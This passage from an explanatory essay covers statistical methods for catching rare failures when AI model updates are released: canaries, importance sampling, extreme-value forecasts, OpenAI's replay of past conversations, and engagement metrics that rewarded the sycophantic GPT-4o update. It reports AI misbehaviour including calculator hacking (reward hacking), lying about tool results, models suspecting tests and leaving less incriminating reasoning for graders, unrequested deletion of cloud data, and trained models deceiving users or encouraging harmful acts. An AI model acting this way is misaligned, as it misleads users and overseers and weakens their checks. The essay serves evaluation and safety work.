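sessions per group. Within the affected segment the drop is ten points, and the formula gives 7.85 × [0.09 + 0.16] / 0.1² ≈ 196. Since one session in 50 belongs to the segment, a random sample of about 9,800 sessions per group contains enough of them. The other 98% of sessions contribute only noise to the pooled comparison.

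Engineers sometimes know the segment because the change defines it. One of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026 took effect only after a session had been idle for an hour, so engineers could have compared only those sessions between the canary and the control. Experimenters call this a triggered analysis. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes how to estimate the effect among triggered users and multiply it by their share of all users to get the overall effect. Triggered users also tend to be more alike than users in general, as *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) points out, which reduces the noise further.

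This works less well for new weights. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) defines a trigger as a case where the two versions' outputs differ, and notes that finding every such case takes a lot of resources. Changing the weights changes the wording of many answers, so a trigger defined this way would exclude little of the traffic.

The team can instead divide all traffic into segments and test each one. Extra segments raise the risk of a false alarm just as extra metrics do. With 50 segments of 2% each, a Bonferroni correction raises the required sample from 9,800 sessions per group to about 21,300, which is still a seventeenth of what the pooled test needs.

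Choosing the right segments is much harder. If the team divides traffic by language but the update harms long conversations in every language, each segment has the same 0.2-point drop as the total, and the smaller samples make that drop harder to detect.

Failures can be concentrated in segments that nobody would think to track on a dashboard, such as prompts containing a particular number. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. When asked for 2/7 of 84, the model answered 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of a Qwen model's failures on another problem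 and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third. These are the most striking cases, and they come from small models on artificial problems, but failures were concentrated for most of the models and problems tested.

### Averages that depend on a few heavy users

Many live metrics are averages per user, such as messages sent or money spent, and a few heavy users can account for most of the variation in them. For an average, the sample-size formula is

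n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation across users and δ is the difference to detect. Take a hypothetical service on which 99% of users send 10 messages a week and 1% send 1,000. The average is 19.9 and the standard deviation is about 98.5, so detecting a 5% fall takes about 154,000 users per group.

The usual remedy is to cap extreme values. If the team counts at most 100 messages per user, it needs only about 4,200 users per group to detect a 5% fall in the capped average. But if the update frustrates heavy users so much that they send 500 messages instead of 1,000, the capped average stays the same even though the raw average falls by a quarter. Heavy users may be the first to encounter faults in long or complicated sessions, so a team that caps its metrics should also look at those users separately.

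Other remedies also give up information. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) suggests replacing an amount with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the user bought anything. In *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025), Charette and Boudreault combine trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme users, with an adjustment for each user's behaviour before the experiment. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) found in simulations that the best cap depended on the size of the experiment.

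In *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at ShareChat, an Indian social media company where users buy virtual currency to give to live streamers. The top 0.01% of users dominated the variance in spending. With 10% of traffic in the experiment, the smallest detectable change was about 136% of the average, so spending could have doubled without the experiment detecting it. They grouped users by past spending, compared the versions within each group, and weighted the results by each group's share of the whole platform. This reduced the smallest detectable change to about 10%.

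Variance fell by more than 99%, which would have made the test statistic about ten times larger had the measured difference stayed the same. But the weighting also shrank the difference, so the statistic grew by a factor of only 1.36, equivalent to needing 45% less traffic. Pokharna and colleagues say that their metric is insensitive to effects confined to the heaviest spenders. They show teams both the raw and adjusted figures because a disagreement between them can indicate such an effect.

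A small canary often contains none of the heaviest users, so both its average and its estimated variance tend to be too low. Gong and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups from the same data on videos published per user, with 9,000 users split five to one. Under the standard test, the smaller group should have come out significantly lower in 2.5% of the draws and significantly higher in another 2.5%, but the actual rates were about 5% and 1.2%. If the smaller group is the canary and the metric is complaints per user, this bias makes a harmless update look beneficial too often and a harmful one harder to detect.

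With about 35,000 users, each error rate was within roughly one percentage point of its target. Correcting the test for skewness achieved the same accuracy with about 18,000 users. For some metrics, such as virtual gifts received, the uncorrected test would need hundreds of millions of users.

### Sampling where failures are likely

A team running a live canary can choose which users to enrol and which conversations to review, even though it can't control what users send. This lets it use stratified sampling, which means sampling each segment separately and weighting the results by the segment's share of all traffic. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about medication, which make up 1% of the total, and affects 1 in 100 of them, for an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2,300 medication conversations per group. A random sample of 235,000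 conversations contains about as many, and the rest don't help detect this failure. Reviewers could read 2,300 conversations closely, so stratified sampling is especially useful when user flags are unreliable.

If the team does not know where the failures are, it can search for them offline. Kim and colleagues start by sampling their mathematics problems evenly, note which names and numbers appear in the failures, sample those more often, and repeat. They then correct for the oversampling with importance sampling, which estimates the failure rate as

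(1/N) × Σ f(z) × P(z)/Q(z)

Here f(z) is 1 if the model fails on input z and 0 otherwise, P(z) is the input's probability under the original distribution, and Q(z) is its probability under the new one. If the team samples an input 100 times as often as it would under the original distribution, that input counts for one hundredth as much.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Its relative error was about 1%, small enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate. The method benefited from problems with known answers and a complete list of the values that could vary, which ordinary conversations lack.

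Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the randomness in a model's answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they alter the model's internal activations to make a less safe copy and sample from that. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy fails 1,000 times as often and in the same ways, 1,000 runs of the copy give as many failures as a million runs of the original. In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

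The copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that this reweighting was the more accurate approach for short code, which could fail in only one way. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off. Their method therefore combines reweighting with extrapolation. The method reverses the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. It then measures how steeply the failure rate changes at that point and extends that slope back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured value.

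Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a similar extrapolation between a model and a less safe variant. They identified which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling. They warn that the linear trend they extrapolate is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

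These methods require a kind of access that a company has to its own models. Their estimates are too inaccurate for some decisions, since an estimate that may be off by a factor of three cannot reliably show that a failure has become twice as common. The methods are better suited to detecting an update that makes a failure ten or a hundred times as common.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only a model's replies. Eshra and colleagues note that direct methods, including OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations through a new model, become less precise when an event is very rare. Their method breaks the rare event into steps. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If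 one prompt in ten passes each of three steps, the final event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often real users would meet the behaviour.

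### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Some failures are too rare to appear in any pre-release test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

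*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tries to predict such failures from near misses. For each test prompt, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a very small p is informative. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions. They then extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

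Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability p of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, then −log p (using natural logarithms) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

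Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. Across these tests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) because some forecasts were far off. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

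Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But the method needed hundreds of answers to some prompts, and the study's largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from a canary to billions of conversations could require more.

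The forecast also assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it will tend to be too low if a risky kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

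One proposal is to fine-tune the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a median factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts. A company that did this would change the model in order to measure it, so it would have to check the retrained version for regressions too.

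## Replaying past conversations before release

Test prompts give reliable forecasts only if they resemble real use, and a company that already runs a chatbot has a huge supply of real prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use them, called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It uses the rate at which the new replies go wrong to forecast what users will encounter after the release.

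### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick users' messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that point. The candidate model then writes the next reply, in conditions that match the live service as closely as they can manage. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. For each kind they already track, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) marks the replies that show it. If it marks 20 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

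The people who wrote the messages never see the new replies, so the size of the test depends on computing time and stored conversations, not on how many users the company is willing to expose. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 takes 235,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a week would need 23 weeks to collect that many with a 1% canary, but it has them in storage after two days, if its users allow it to reuse them. The old and new models can also answer the same messages, which gives the paired comparison that a live canary usually lacks.

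Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and recognising a test could change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard evaluations.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

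The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved its software, and froze a revised set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

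OpenAI already had a test built from "challenging prompts", past messages that had made its models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so across three updates there were 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the test, so it predicted no change. In five of the 13 cases only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. If the methods were equally accurate, a split this lopsided in either direction would happen about one time in 16, so the results are encouraging but only weak evidence that the simulation is better.

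The forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5×, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the behaviours for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. For the first three, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change, and for the last three it was less accurate.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
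|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). That average depends heavily on a few behaviours. The loss on fabricated facts roughly cancels the gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The p-value was 0.20 before the team corrected a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead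 of 267.7.

The simulation did better on behaviours that changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by at least 1.5×, and on only three of the other nine. Companies most need to know about the large changes, but judging the simulation on those alone favours it, because the no-change assumption is always wrong by at least 1.5× there. Nobody can know before the release which behaviours will change that much.

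### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers intended. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. They found it when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so a replay in 2025 could have revealed it to the company. The replayed conversations did not have to contain calculator hacking already, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its own replies.

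For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error cannot explain a miss that large, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the true rate and only three or four at the forecast rate. By the usual sample-size formula, a live canary with a reliable grader would have had an 80% chance of detecting the increase with about 62,000 replies per group. A good replay result therefore does not justify skipping the canary.

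Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. A perfect simulation would reproduce the rates seen in real use, so any gap beyond chance comes from the simulation. They compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which differs only in the traffic. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Without simulation error, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5×. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

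Conversations that use tools are harder to replay, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the real and simulated versions of a session's last turn and had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

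### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also looked at weekly rates under each of the three earlier models. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The difference between models exceeded the variation within a deployment only for behaviours whose changes were above the 75th percentile.

They warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the variation does not show the effect of users' changing habits alone. Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample averages about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only two or three times a week.

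A live metric has no single baseline for judging a new version, because it varies even under the old model. Suppose the old model's failure rate ranges from 20 to 40 per 100,000 from week to week. A canary at 35 would look like a serious regression after a week at 20 and an improvement after a week at 40. Running a control group at the same time removes the shifts that affect both versions, but a two-day canary still covers very little of the range.

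Replays have the same problem because their conversations come from the past. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from nearly all of December and January. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts, although a longer period covers more seasonal variation.

### What a replay leaves out

In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare appears once on average in a sample of 200,000, and by the rule of three it takes 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one. More computing makes rarer behaviours measurable, and so could stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for later versions.

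The lowest detectable rate is higher when searching for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds. They calculate that this rules out new kinds of misaligned behaviour with rates above about 1 in 35,000, provided that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking, which is fairly common.

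Every rate also depends on the grader. The same grader measures the rate for the forecast and again after release, so the forecast can match the later rate even if the grader misses most of the behaviour both times. The grader can also overstate a rate. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes an apparent increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI thought the increase might be partly false, because it suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had led the grader to flag good replies. For deception, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model knows a statement is untrue. This works only as long as models reason legibly and do not hide their intentions.

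A replay tests one reply at a time. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation, so a replay misses cases where the new model would have steered the user elsewhere from the first message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But the grader judged only the final reply for each tracked behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about harms that build up over many turns or weeks.

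Old conversations also contain only what people asked of old models. If a new version can do something its predecessor could not, users will bring it tasks that don't appear in those conversations. The study's sample was narrower than that, because it excluded business accounts, temporary chats, programming through Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. It would therefore have missed a regression in reading attached spreadsheets.

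### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot read ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to their publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer the last message in 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of behaviour forecast from the answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time.

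*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though the conversations were over a year older than the model. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but errors for detecting concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

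The public conversations were much less useful for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest, though the 3.6× average suggests that a few very large errors account for much of the difference. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model has little opportunity in such conversations to falsely claim that it has finished a task.

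### Use in later releases

OpenAI used replays for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before it published the study, and described the pipeline as "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that by July the company had changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A published forecast can be checked only if the company keeps measuring the same way until the results are in.

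For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI compared the new model's replays with replays by GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, so simulation errors that affect both models equally cancel. From the replays, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI tested each behaviour at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. At that level, testing 20 unchanged behaviours would produce two false alarms on average. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

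OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding sessions. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's real use inside the company showed increases of similar size, which is some evidence that the regression found in the replay was real.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover internal coding work but not ChatGPT conversations. Across 54,218 replayed tasks, the grader flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That difference is too large to be chance, but Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had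 about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Since the grader relied on that reasoning, some of the improvement may come from misbehaviour being harder to see.

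## Engagement and approval metrics that reward a harmful change

Some harmful changes raise approval ratings and usage figures, so these metrics can mislead more than a grader that misses failures. A grader that misses half the failures in both versions still counts more of them in the version that fails more often.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of conversations under the old version of a chatbot. The new version flatters people who ask for personal advice, and the thumbs-up rate in those conversations, which are a tenth of the total, doubles to 10%. Other users notice no difference, so the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. Suppose the flattery also raises the share of conversations in which the model endorses a dangerous decision, such as stopping a medication, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

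By the usual formula for 80% power, a canary needs about 31,000 conversations per group to confirm the rise in thumbs-up ratings and about 235,000 to confirm the rise in dangerous replies. With 31,000 per group, the team has less than a one in five chance of detecting the rise in dangerous replies, even if it recognises every such reply.

### Why more data makes it worse

Collecting more data is the normal cure for a noisy metric. For a metric with the wrong sign, meaning one that rises when behaviour gets worse, it makes the wrong verdict more certain. In this example, the probability that the canary shows a significant improvement in thumbs-up ratings grows with the sample:

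| Conversations per group | Chance of a significant "improvement" |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 31,000 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

A non-inferiority test would not catch the flattering version, because a metric that has gone up will pass with any margin once the sample is large enough. The Spotify rule requires one success metric to improve and every guardrail to hold, so the flattering version would pass that too unless a guardrail measured flattery or its effects.

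The team could combine benefit and harm in a single score. Per million conversations, the update brings 5,000 extra thumbs-up ratings and 100 extra dangerous replies, so the score falls only if the team counts one dangerous reply as worse than 50 thumbs-up ratings. No statistical method can supply that weight. Even if the team counted each dangerous reply as equal to 1,000 thumbs-up ratings, the canary would need about 261,000 conversations per group to detect the drop in the score, because the rare harm still determines the sample size.

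### Bad search results and higher revenue

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives cared most about its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by their main measures.

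To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries are the product of the number of users, sessions per user and queries per session, where a session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret because it can rise when people are struggling and fall when they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key metric, on the grounds that satisfied users come back more often. Total queries can rise even when sessions per user falls. For example, if a fault raised queries per session by 12.5% and cut sessions per user by 2%, total queries would still go up by about 10%.

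Bing kept revenue as a metric but weighs it against sessions per user and several other measures, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments. A metric that rises with good changes and falls with bad ones can still be hard to move and hard to measure. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer did not narrow the confidence interval around the percentage change.

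They also describe a metric that rose because of how it was recorded. Engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result, which made the page slightly slower, and the number of recorded clicks went up. The delay gave browsers more time to send the record of each click before they left the page.

It can take a long time to prove that a change that wins an A/B test is harmful. Greg Linden (2012) recalled on his blog that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon when he worked there. They stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were reducing both revenue and customers' long-term happiness.

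### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Return visits, which had been the remedy at Bing, helped get a harmful ChatGPT update released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. For that month's update to GPT-4o, engineers made many candidate versions, then ran an A/B test on some users with the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

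The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included fresher data, better use of memory from a user's earlier conversations, and an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

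OpenAI was therefore judging the update partly by the kind of rating it had trained the model to earn. Training on ratings tends to raise ratings whether or not the answers get better, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked.

The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, and its published rules for model behaviour told the model not to flatter people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

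Some of OpenAI's staff did notice a problem. According to OpenAI, some of the experienced testers who try each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation. They also report, citing three employees, that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

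The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT's reply included "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

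OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

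The version that OpenAI restored, a late March update that employees called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. With GG as the control, even a perfect sycophancy metric would have measured only how much more HH flattered people than GG did, and any later version that flattered them as much as GG would have passed.

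### Why people approve of answers that mislead them

The release does not show how the flattery affected the people who liked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval and judgement in the same people. They first checked how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. On requests for general advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

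The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what they had done.

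The table shows how average ratings from people who got the sycophantic replies differed from those of the other group, in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
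| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |

A company can easily collect measures like the last three, and all three favour the sycophantic model. In the live experiment, it scored 0.46 points higher on quality on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). If an A/B test with the same 800 people had recorded only quality, the sycophantic model would have clearly won.

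Asking users whether the chatbot was honest would not have corrected the result, because the sycophantic model scored higher on the trust scale, where participants rated the model's truthfulness and integrity. Participants also described the two models as objective or fair about equally often.

The experiments exaggerate the difference that a real update would make. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one set of instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. No group talked to a neutral model, and most updates change a model much less than that. In the live experiment, no outsider had judged the participants' conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and the disapproving model would then have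 misled them. The imagined disputes avoid this weakness because the forum had given a verdict on each one, and they produced the larger effects. All the measures were taken straight after the conversation, and people who intend to apologise or use a model again may not do so. A canary could still go badly wrong with much smaller effects, since it has far more than 800 users.

### Training on users' ratings

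If people reward flattery, training on their ratings should produce more of it, and possibly something worse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation several months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

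Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always returned an error the user could not see, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and they gave good ratings to replies that supported these wishes. The model learned to encourage the users to act on them.

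Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise those users from their character descriptions. It encouraged them and continued to give everyone else sensible advice.

On a live metric, this would look like an ordinary improvement. Suppose the thumbs-up rate rises from 5% to 30% among the susceptible 2% of users and stays at 5% among everyone else. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%, the same as in the personal-advice example and the same as if the update had pleased all users slightly more. A breakdown by user could distinguish these cases. If most of a rise in approval comes from a few people, someone should read their conversations (with permission) before counting the rise as a success.

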